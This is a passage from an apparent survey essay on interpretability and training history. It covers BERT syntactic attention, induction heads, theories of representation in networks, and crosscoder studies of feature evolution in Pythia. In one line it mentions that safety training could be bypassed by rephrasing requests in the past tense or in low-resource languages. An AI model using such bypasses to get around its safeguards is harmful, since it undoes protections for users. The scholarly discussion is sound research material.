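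Only explaining why the selective neurons are there required checkpoints from training. Ablating the finished ResNet-50 was enough to refute the claim that the network relies mainly on these neurons, because the most selective ones in the early and intermediate layers mattered less than random neurons, as earlier researchers had found in other networks. Leavitt and Morcos then trained new networks and compared only the finished results, which showed that networks can do without selective neurons. To explain why the neurons are there, Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network behaves almost linearly at first, so all its layers pick up the same crude shortcuts together. In support, they found that early and late layers had very similar representations in the first epochs and much less similar ones afterwards, but they present the explanation as speculation.

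### Syntactic attention in BERT

Syntactic attention provides a stronger case for history. BERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head may link a verb to its object and another an adjective to its noun. Researchers who examined finished models disagreed, in effect, about whether this specialisation matters. Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others. But Saphra reports in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that, across 25 separately trained BERT models, how syntactic a model's attention was did not correlate significantly with how well it handled grammar.

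In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models, tracking their syntactic attention and grammatical ability throughout. They measured syntactic attention by how accurately the heads' attention recovered the grammatical links that linguists had marked in newspaper text. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. In all three training runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly at around 20,000 steps, just as the loss began to drop steeply, and BLiMP scores jumped immediately afterwards.

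Sequence alone doesn't prove that one caused the other, so Chen and colleagues intervened on training. They added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

Here L_MLM is the ordinary loss, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words i and j. A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The results below are from after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs each. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

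| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Encouraging syntactic attention made the jumps in syntactic attention and grammar come sooner, and suppressing it prevented both. The models in the second row of the table had a much higher loss and still scored 0.74 on BLiMP, which is evidence that suppression didn't harm grammar merely by making the model worse overall.

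Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal margin over chance. They also concede that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of what they had missed. Because they suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, their results cannot establish whether the models needed it to learn grammar or need it whenever they apply what they have learned.

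Temporary suppression tests the role of history more directly, because all the models finish training under the same loss. Under suppression, the loss showed an early bend at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the start of an alternative strategy. Models released from suppression well before that point developed syntactic attention sooner and more strongly than usual. Models released well after it never showed the sudden rise, though their overall quality was only slightly worse. The worst results came from changing the loss while the alternative strategy was forming. The advantage of early release, shown in the table's last row, was no longer significant in longer runs.

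A better test on a finished BERT could probably have shown what the model uses when it judges a sentence. A researcher could replace the syntactic heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences, which disturbs the network less than deleting them, and see which judgements change. But no test on a finished model could establish that preventing one structure from forming prevents an ability from appearing later, or that the structure can no longer form after a certain point in training, because these are facts about how the model learns. The training experiments also gave researchers a reason to take syntactic attention seriously when the evidence from finished models was mixed, so this case supports the evidential claim better than the selective neurons do.

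### Induction heads and in-context learning

If a text mentions "Marlow Street" once and later reaches "Marlow" again, the next word is probably "Street". An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises its probability. In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), defined the heads by this copying behaviour because analysing the weights directly is much harder in large models. They also tried to show that the same heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including tasks that involve more than literal copying.

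Training history was an important part of their case. Biderman and colleagues recount that induction heads formed abruptly early in training, alongside an increase in in-context learning. Saphra reasons in her interview that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. This is a reasonable test of a hypothesis, since a head that formed long after the ability could not have produced it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because many things change quickly early in training, and two of them can coincide because both depend on something else.

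Tests on a finished model soon complicated the link. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined how the language model GPT-J handles prompts that teach a task by example, such as a list of countries with their capitals. The heads with the largest causal effect attended mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. But several heads with large effects did not behave like induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, so another kind of head also seems to help the model perform these tasks. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), treat the two kinds as distinct but correlated mechanisms in a range of models, including the Pythia family.

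Later studies of training further complicated the association between induction heads and in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2023) for the finding that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training. They also read Yin and Steinhardt as showing that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. They count the episode as a success for training analysis, and say that an association deserves confidence if it is confirmed throughout training and in different settings. The findings they list do not quite fit that description, because they suggest that the association changes during training.

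Training history helped in this case mostly by identifying candidates to test. A sudden change during training pointed to induction heads, but learning what they contributed at one checkpoint required ablation and similar interventions on that checkpoint. Researchers needed multiple checkpoints to discover that an ability can appear and later disappear. A researcher with only the final weights might correctly report that a model is poor at learning from its prompt without knowing that it had once been better.

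### Objections to a science of training

Biderman and colleagues argue that studying training is a good use of researchers' time, so the four objections they answer do not include the screening-off argument.

One objection is that engineering is enough, since systems keep improving through experiments, benchmarks and repairs without a deeper theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that these improvements are real but fragile, because without predictive theories nobody can anticipate failures, and success at one scale is a poor guide to the next. They give good examples, including safety training that users could get around by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. These examples show that current methods have weaknesses, but not that theories of training would do better. Their best example of prediction, scaling laws for loss, is itself a fitted regularity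 that engineers can use without knowing why it holds.

The case for theory is most convincing against sceptics who say that networks are too complex, or training too random, for any useful theory to exist. Thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes, and partial theories of neural networks already make some correct predictions. Biderman and colleagues describe a hypothesis that models are more likely to memorise text that appears later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods did. Progress has been uneven, however, and Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that predicting which specific passages a large model will memorise, without training it first, remains an open problem.

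Others expect AI systems to take over the research, and think human understanding will not matter if automated experiments reliably produce better models. Biderman and colleagues answer that this confuses optimisation with understanding, and would leave people iterating faster on systems whose failures they still could not foresee. That is true if the automated process is opaque. But their opponents already consider understanding dispensable, so Biderman and colleagues need to show what people would lose in practice without it. They also overlook that automated researchers could study checkpoints and write down theories that people can read and test.

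The last objection is that companies are releasing models now, and reducing harm can't wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues largely accept this, and propose to supplement, not replace, safeguards applied after training. They overreach when they call jailbreaks and similar failures a direct result of the habit of fixing problems afterwards. To support that, they would need to compare models shaped by developers during training with models patched later, which is the kind of evidence they ask of others. They make a better case for the more modest claim that developers who understand how a dangerous behaviour forms may be able to stop it from forming, which is no longer possible once the model is finished.

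## Does what a state represents depend on its past?

The constitutive claim requires that two networks with identical weights and activations can still differ in some way. Philosophers of mind have proposed that the activations might be about different things. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery have the same paper and ink, but only the genuine one is legal money, because of where it came from. Some philosophers think that what a mental state represents (its content) depends on its past in much the same way.

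Suppose the activation along one direction in a later layer of an image classifier is high, say 0.9, when a photograph shows a bird, and usually close to zero otherwise. Engineers trained this network on photographs that people had labelled "bird" or "no bird". A second network has the same weights, but only because a faulty memory chip happened to fill them in that way at random. Both networks give 0.9 for a photograph of a sparrow and for one of a wooden decoy duck. Does the activation represent a bird in both networks, and has either of them made a mistake about the decoy?

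### Surroundings and history

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on the other planet could have been in the same internal state when they used the word "water", but Putnam argued that they were still talking about different liquids. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge described a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. But if doctors and other speakers had used "arthritis" for thigh ailments too, a patient with the same body and physical history would have had a different belief, which could have been true. Externalism is the view that facts outside a person, such as these, help determine the content of their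 words and beliefs.

Both cases depend on a person's surroundings, and Burge's case keeps the patient's bodily history the same. A similar case for the classifier would have two groups of labellers, one of which counts bats as birds. If the photographs include no bats, both groups will give the same labels, and training can produce the same weights. Burge's reasoning suggests that the activations might still represent different things. However, his patient would accept a doctor's correction about what "arthritis" means, and the classifier has no obvious equivalent.

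In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body in a swamp and, by chance, turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did, but Davidson held that it means nothing by the word "house" because it never learned the word. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, treat the case as a challenge to historical theories, since Swampman's internal states have the same causal organisation as an ordinary person's. The randomly assembled classifier is the same kind of case, and people's intuitions about both may well differ. The need to explain error provides a better argument for historical theories.

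### How an activation can be wrong

The simplest theory of content is informational and holds that an activation represents whatever it carries information about, regardless of its history. A probe measures roughly this information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that informational theories explain why probes would be relevant to representation.

Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren use against claims about representation in large models, is that this theory cannot account for mistakes. The activation in the bird classifier is high for birds, but also for decoys and for certain patterns of light reaching the camera. If it represents whatever makes it high, it represents something like "bird or decoy", and 0.9 is correct for the wooden duck. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the general point that information is always true,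 whereas a representation may be false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that one of the main reasons philosophers add history to theories of content is to explain misrepresentation. Neurons in the visual area V1 have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. When one of them fires with no edge present, it fails to perform that function and so misrepresents. Theories that tie content to function in this way are called teleosemantic.

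### Two ideas of function

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) gave a definition of function that such theories can use. The function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan developed a related idea into a theory of content in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In *Biosemantics* (1989), she emphasised the parts of a system that use a representation. On her account, the representation's content is the condition that must hold for those parts to do their job in the way that explains their past success.

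In the trained classifier, the output layer uses the activation to answer "bird". During training, that answer lowered the loss when the photograph contained a bird, which helps explain why the network came to work this way. The activation therefore represents birds, and 0.9 is an error for the decoy. No part of the randomly assembled network is there because of what it does, so its activation has no function of this kind. It therefore represents nothing, and its response to the decoy cannot be an error.

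Whether the trained network makes an error when it answers 0.9 for a decoy depends on the details of its training. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses the standard example of a frog that snaps at small black flying things. Snapping persisted in frogs because those things were usually flies, or usually nutritious, so catching an inedible pellet is a failure. If the classifier's labellers had marked decoys as birds, training would have rewarded 0.9 for decoys too, and the answer would not be an error. If the photographs contained no decoys, the labels alone don't determine whether training selected for birds or for bird-shaped objects. A historical theorist then has to argue, as with the frog, that birds rather than bird-shaped objects explain the success.

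Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function without reference to the past, as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump if someone wants to explain circulation, but its noise also has a function if they want to explain how a doctor diagnoses a patient by listening. Cummins was writing about functions rather than content, but his idea extends easily to the classifier. In both networks, the activation contributes to the capacity to sort photographs. Whether the decoy counts as an error depends on how the analyst defines that capacity, and the answer is always the same for both networks. The decoy is an error if the capacity is sorting birds from everything else, and a success if it is sorting bird-shaped objects.

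Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) keeps the idea that content depends on history but accepts histories much shorter than evolution. Williams explains that, for Shea, a function can come from natural selection, from contributing to an individual system's survival, or from learning from feedback. A trained classifier gets its function through learning. Landau and Keren report that Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results. The randomly assembled classifier could do the same if engineers trained it further on labelled photographs. An engineer who kept it because it found birds might also give it a function, since people's design choices can count as a kind of selection.

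This makes it hard to say when a state starts to have content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system that already uses them in an organised way, and takes that organisation for granted. The classifier's later layers do nothing useful with the activation at the first step of training, but they do by the end. A theory that applies only once the organisation is in place does not identify the checkpoint at which the activation starts to represent birds.

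### Structure without history

Other theories start from the arrangement of many states. A map represents a city partly because distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground, and activations can preserve relations between things in a similar way. For example, language models trained on text tend to have similar activations for the names of similar colours.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the idea into a definition that researchers can test. Applied to the classifier, it requires that

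φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

for each scene w. Here α is the process of taking the photograph, f is the part of the network that computes the activations, and g is a simple function, such as a linear probe. On the other side, φ is a simple description of the scene, such as a person's judgement of whether it contains a bird. The equation says that reading the activations gives the same answer as looking at the scene. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function of the raw input would have worked, which rules out networks that merely pass along what was already easy to read. By this definition, the randomly assembled classifier has a "learned" world model, although it never learned anything.

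The definition suits experiments, but it does not provide a standard of error. Williams adds that almost any structure corresponds to something. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams holds that a correspondence grounds content only if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relations and the system succeeds because those relations match the external ones.

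Merullo and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such sensitivity. They took a vector that a language model added while turning "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it in other prompts. It tended to turn other countries into their capitals, though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Even if it had worked every time, this would show only that the model uses the relation. Whether the model succeeds by using it depends on what the model is supposed to do, and Williams uses training history to determine that. So a theory that began with structure alone also needs the past, unless someone stipulates the task.

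| What fixes content | Trained classifier | Randomly assembled classifier | Is 0.9 an error for the decoy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present correlation | Represents whatever raises the activation | The same | No |
| Selection or learning | Represents birds, if birds explain its success in training | Represents nothing until it acquires a suitable history | Only in the trained network |
| Present causal role | Depends on the capacity under study | The same | Depends on that capacity |
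| Structural correspondence alone | Represents anything with a matching structure | The same | No standard of error |
| Structural correspondence that explains success, with history setting the task | Can represent birds | Has the structure but no task | Only in the trained network |

### Language models and the world outside text

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to language models, many of which have only received text. They ask whether the vectors in such a model can be about dogs or uranium, or only about patterns of words. On their account, for a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

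Text meets the information condition indirectly, because the people who write it are in contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony, which lets people think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. The historical condition is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Their main argument therefore concerns a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores serve as the model's rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of producing true statements because raters are told to prefer truthful answers.

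Williams reaches a similar conclusion with a different example. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone notices. A model that has only been through pretraining still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because that remains the most probable next word, but a model that RLHF has shaped to give true answers now fails if it says the same. The two models might produce the answer through similar internal steps and differ only in whether it counts as a mistake.

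However, Williams's reason for denying that pretraining selects for truth also threatens the claim about RLHF. Williams says that probability drives the weight changes in pretraining, and that truth only tends to accompany it. In RLHF, the reward network's score drives the changes, and it imitates the raters' preferences. If the raters share a false belief, training rewards the false answer, so by the same reasoning it has selected for approval rather than truth. A defender could reply that facts often cause the approval, which is plausible when raters look the answer up but less so when they go by how convincing it sounds. The bird classifier raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since its loss depends on what labellers wrote.

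Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through human raters. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model only has its words judged. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics loses its force outside the organisms for which philosophers devised it. If the indirect connection is the only problem, that conclusion is too quick, because beliefs based on testimony are also connected to the world through other people. The objection is stronger if the problem is that raters can approve false statements or reject true ones, which the comparison with uranium doesn't address.

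Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument that does not depend on raters. In a 2026 blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they discuss models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. These models develop internal states that track the board position and affect the output. Tracking the board helps with prediction, so training may have selected for it directly. In their 2023 paper, they also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model temporary functions without changing its weights. If so, some of the relevant history is in the context, and a full snapshot already contains it.

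Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) makes representation depend less on history. On her account, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the activation can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test the first two conditions with probes and interventions. Williams notes that Harding is willing to stipulate the task instead of looking for one that holds independently of human interpretation. On Harding's account, then, the randomly assembled classifier could represent birds, and be wrong about the decoy, once a researcher had specified bird recognition as the task.

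### Whether historical content explains anything

The screening-off argument suggests an objection to every historical theory. If a state's content depends on the past, that content seems to have no effect on what the network does next.

Teleosemantic theorists can accept this and still hold that content explains success and error. The output "bird" has the same physical cause in both classifiers. But the trained one gets sparrows right because training kept this response for matching the presence of birds, whereas the other gets them right by coincidence. Harding similarly wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, and therefore requires that misrepresentation be possible.

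*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither. The classifier could represent a sparrow correctly and still answer "no bird" because of a fault in its output layer. This shows that content is at most part of an explanation, and teleosemantic theorists can accept this. A more serious difficulty is that much of their explanation concerns how the response arose, and defenders of snapshot analysis already agree that history is needed for that. The remaining part is the standard by which 0.9 is a mistake for the decoy, whatever the user wants.

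How much a state's history matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect a good theory of content for networks to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the internal states that carry content, and help predict what interventions will do. History can help explain error and rule out accidental correlations, but it doesn't help predict the effect of an intervention once someone knows the weights and context. The constitutive claim is therefore defensible for explanations that include what an activation represents and whether it is mistaken, but it fails for explanations of how the network computes its output.

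### Different theories, different experiments

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects interventions on activations with theories on which a state's content depends on how the system uses it. It also notes that informational theories rely more on correlations in the current environment, whereas teleological theories rely on correlations in the environment where the system evolved or possibly learned. Suppose a shop that sells decoys installs the bird classifier. If content depends on current correlations, the activation may come to represent decoys, and the probe needs photographs from the shop. On a teleological theory, the activation still represents birds, and the network is now wrong most of the time.

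The teleosemantic researcher would need to study the training photographs. If most of the birds sat on feeders, the useful photographs are those of empty feeders and of birds on the ground, because their labels show whether training rewarded a response to birds or to feeders. The labelling instructions also matter. A researcher who follows Cummins could ignore all this, but would have to state which capacity the activation is supposed to help explain before calling any response an error.

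Williams proposes an experiment for structural theories. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital, so the structure of word use differs from the structure of geography. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match one structure more closely, then the other, and see which change improves performance more. The measure of performance would depend on the model's training history. Researchers would use the probability of the answers if the model has only been pretrained, and their truth if RLHF has trained it to be truthful.

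Williams uses this point to criticise *More than Correlation* (2023), which experimented on the language models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. The paper shifted the activations for a city away from those that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Neither model had been through RLHF, so by Williams's standard the paper should have scored the answers by how probable they were in text. It should also have tested the rival structure of word use.

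Even a careful study of training may not match a network's state to a human concept such as "bird". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks could have partly alien contents, since training rewards them for tracking whatever helps with prediction, which need not match any human concept. A probe for birds would not by itself reveal the mismatch.

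## Following features and circuits through training

Repeating an analysis at several checkpoints, as Saphra advises, requires deciding what counts as the same head or feature at each one. Attention heads are fairly easy to match, because the fourth head of layer 3 occupies the same place in every checkpoint, even if its behaviour changes. Features are harder to match, because a feature is usually a direction in activation space, and training can rotate that direction without changing how the network uses it.

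Suppose a toy network's activations contain just two numbers, and it marks plural nouns by adding (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (0, 1) at a later one. If the layers that use these activations have changed to match, the network handles plurals equally well at both checkpoints. But a probe fitted at the earlier checkpoint reads only the first number, so it would not detect plurals at the later one. A researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network no longer represented them.

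Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint solves the problem for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. It doesn't help with features that an SAE discovers, because every SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 512 at one checkpoint has no connection with feature 512 at the next. Biderman and colleagues point out that SAEs with different random starting points can also learn different features, so a feature that seems to appear during training may be one that the earlier SAE missed. Researchers therefore need to decide what makes two features the same, which could be having the same direction, being active on the same tokens, or playing the same role in the computation. In the toy network, the direction changes while the other two stay the same.

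They also need the checkpoints. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, chose Pythia because no other public suite offered checkpoints for such a variety of model sizes and training configurations. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (the random initial weights), at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run covers about 300 billion. The OLMo suite includes a small model with checkpoints up to 3 trillion tokens, and BLOOM's checkpoints come from training on many languages. Few studies use every checkpoint. An interpretability course from the Bau Lab recommends using 8 to 15, mostly from early in training.

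### Matching features by their activity

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. They run the same 20,000 tokens through two successive checkpoints and record how strongly every feature responds to each token. For a feature u at the earlier checkpoint and a feature v at the later one, they compute the correlation

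r(u, v) = Σ_t (u_t − ū)(v_t − v̄) / √[Σ_t (u_t − ū)² × Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²]

where u_t is the activation of u on token t, and ū is its average. A procedure called Hungarian assignment then pairs the features one to one so that the correlations add up to as much as possible. Pairs with a correlation below 0.5 don't count. An earlier feature without a partner has died, a later one without a partner is newly born, and a chain of matches makes up one feature's life history. Directions play no part, so the toy network's plural feature would count as a single feature throughout.

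A small example shows how much the pairing of features matters. There are ten tokens, including "dogs", "cats", "horses" and "cars", and each feature has an activation of 1 on the tokens it responds to and 0 on the rest. At the earlier checkpoint, one feature responds to all four plurals and another only to the pets, "dogs" and "cats". At the later checkpoint, one feature responds to the three animals and another to the two means of transport, "horses" and "cars".

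| Correlation | Animals (later) | Transport (later) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals (earlier) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pets (earlier) | 0.76 | −0.25 |

The plural feature is active on 0.4 of the tokens, the animal feature on 0.3, and both together on 0.3, so their correlation is (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 0.80. If a researcher pairs the most similar features first, the plural feature is matched with the animal feature. That leaves the pet and transport features, whose correlation of −0.25 is below the threshold for a match, so the pet feature counts as having died and the transport feature as new. Hungarian assignment instead pairs pets with animals and plurals with transport, because this gives a higher total correlation (0.76 + 0.61 rather than 0.80 − 0.25). Both earlier features then survive and no new one appears. Neither history is obviously right. In the second, the plural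 feature counts as stable because 0.61 is above the threshold, even though it has lost half its tokens.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were by their own account the first to use crosscoders to study training. They give the same token in the same text to every checkpoint s, which produces an activation h_s at each. An encoder combines these activations into one list of coefficients f_i, nearly all of them zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, a set of directions d_{s,i} that turns the shared coefficients back into that checkpoint's activation:

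ĥ_s = b_s + Σ_i f_i d_{s,i}

Training the crosscoder minimises

L = Σ_s ‖h_s − ĥ_s‖² + λ Σ_s Σ_i Ω(f_i ‖d_{s,i}‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second penalises the use of many features. λ sets the size of the penalty, and Ω is a function that roughly counts the active features. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its direction vector there almost to zero. The length ‖d_{s,i}‖ therefore measures how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint s, and the direction can differ between checkpoints. For the toy network, a crosscoder could learn a single plural feature with the direction (1, 0) at the earlier checkpoint and (0, 1) at the later one.

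The coefficients draw on all the checkpoints, so the length of a feature's direction might misrepresent the feature's strength at any one of them. Ge and colleagues tested this by training probes on each checkpoint's own activations to predict when a feature was active. The probes made larger errors where the feature's direction was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87, so the length is a reasonable measure of strength.

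### How features emerge, turn and fade

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. They found that some features exist before training begins and respond to specific tokens. These features suddenly weaken and recover around step 128, then gradually fade. Most of the others start to form around step 1,000 and peak at different times, some abruptly and some slowly. Before step 1,000, while the loss is falling fastest, the model mostly learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

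Features that form during training tend to last. Most were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints Ge and colleagues took, which is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000. Such a feature could be present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66%, because the checkpoints were concentrated early in training, with 20 of them before step 10,000.

The directions of these features turn sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to where they were before. They then rotate more slowly, and the final directions still resemble those just after the turn. But features that form around step 1,000 hardly exist before it, so part of the sharp turn may come from comparing a direction that meant almost nothing with a meaningful one. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence that a feature can remain the same feature while its direction changes.

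More complex features tend to peak later, but the relationship is modest. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from examples of what activated them, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that respond to repeated sequences mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads form soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000, in most of the Pythia models they studied. Features related to a head's function can therefore arise much later than the head itself.

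Sharing one dictionary does not remove every artefact of matching. Ge and colleagues found several features that all responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. When they made the dictionary larger, the number rose from three to eight, although only about one was present at any checkpoint after step 2,000. The largest dictionary therefore showed more features appearing and disappearing than the smallest. Such cases were rare and mostly involved very frequently active features. They may reflect small real changes in what activates the feature.

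Ge and colleagues connected features with performance on tasks such as choosing the verb in "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's contribution by changing the subject from plural to singular, then multiplying the change in the feature's activation by how strongly the model's preference for the right verb responds to that feature. A feature for plural nouns contributed first. Features that recognise a phrase such as "near the desk", or its ending, became important later, and three of them were the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing the few dozen features with the highest scores disrupted performance across the checkpoints, and on the agreement tasks, keeping only a few dozen restored it. On a harder task that involves identifying a person in a sentence, removing the top features also disrupted performance, but keeping only those features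 did not restore it.

These ablations are good evidence of what the features do at each checkpoint. As with syntactic attention, showing that the model improved because a feature formed would require intervening on training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a similar development in models of about a billion weights from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM suites. They trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time, then estimated how much removing each feature would harm the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint. Dividing each estimate by the sum of all three gives the feature's relative effect:

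R_s = |E_s| / (|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|)

In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns describing people scored 0.02 after 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion, so it played almost no part at the earliest checkpoint. The scores show when a feature matters but not how much, since a feature with tiny effects can have the same scores. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that they approximated the effects from gradients, which doesn't guarantee a causal relationship.

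Early features in these models often responded to particular word fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. New features kept forming after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, some grammatical features served only one language at first, but by the end of training the languages shared many more of the features that mattered for agreement. Languages written in the Latin script shared the most. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages detected punctuation and brackets. All these interpretations depend partly on people's judgement of what the examples that activate a feature most strongly have in common.

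### Circuits that keep their algorithm

Tigges and colleagues repeated a search for whole circuits, rather than individual features, at each Pythia checkpoint, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One of their four tasks used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary". They also ran a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

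At each checkpoint, the method estimates how much performance would change if each connection between components, taken one at a time, carried its activations from the corrupted sentence. It ranks the connections by this estimate and looks for the smallest set that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carry corrupted activations. The researchers then classify the attention heads in the circuit by what they do. For example, a name-mover head attends to the correct name and copies it, while a copy-suppression head lowers the probability of a repeated name.

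Heads with these roles appeared as the models learned the tasks, or just before. Name-mover heads formed after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. Heads could later weaken in their role or stop performing it, while the model remained just as good at the task. Tigges and colleagues concluded that different heads can take over a role without changing the overall algorithm. The circuit's size could also fluctuate considerably, and its membership sometimes changed a lot late in training, though less in larger models.

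Whether the algorithm stays the same depends on how abstractly someone describes it, as with the competing accounts of modular addition. Two sets of heads might both copy the right name but use different information to find it. Under the 80% rule, another mechanism could also contribute to the rest of the performance, and no method can yet confirm that a circuit is complete. The tasks were simple enough for small models. Even so, the results are a practical reason for researchers to be careful about naming individual heads, because a claim that the model copies the right name is more likely to remain true after further training than a claim about which head does it.

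### Do persistent features matter more?

Stecher and colleagues argue that a feature's history reveals how important it is in the finished network. They trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They counted a feature as persistent if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one qualified. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000.

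The definition favours early features, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot be present at four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter definitions strengthen the evidence for early formation, with every feature that meets the strictest one present by step 1,000. That result is guaranteed, because the strictest definition requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, including step 1,000.

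Stecher and colleagues call the persistent features a scaffold because many later features respond to subsets of the tokens that the persistent ones respond to. By the end of training, 64% of active features in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M were connected to the persistent features in this way, either directly or through other features. They describe the older features as recruiting the newer ones, but overlapping activity does not establish that the older features influenced how the newer ones formed. The connected features also respond to fewer tokens on average than the unconnected ones, partly because the method draws connections only from broader features to narrower ones.

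In their most important test, they ablated all the persistent features across the four layers together and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with the rise from ablating a similar number of other features. The features in one comparison group also contained the activity of many narrower features, but had not persisted as long. Those in another group were "leaves", which contained no other feature's activity. The table gives the rise in loss, with 95% intervals in brackets.

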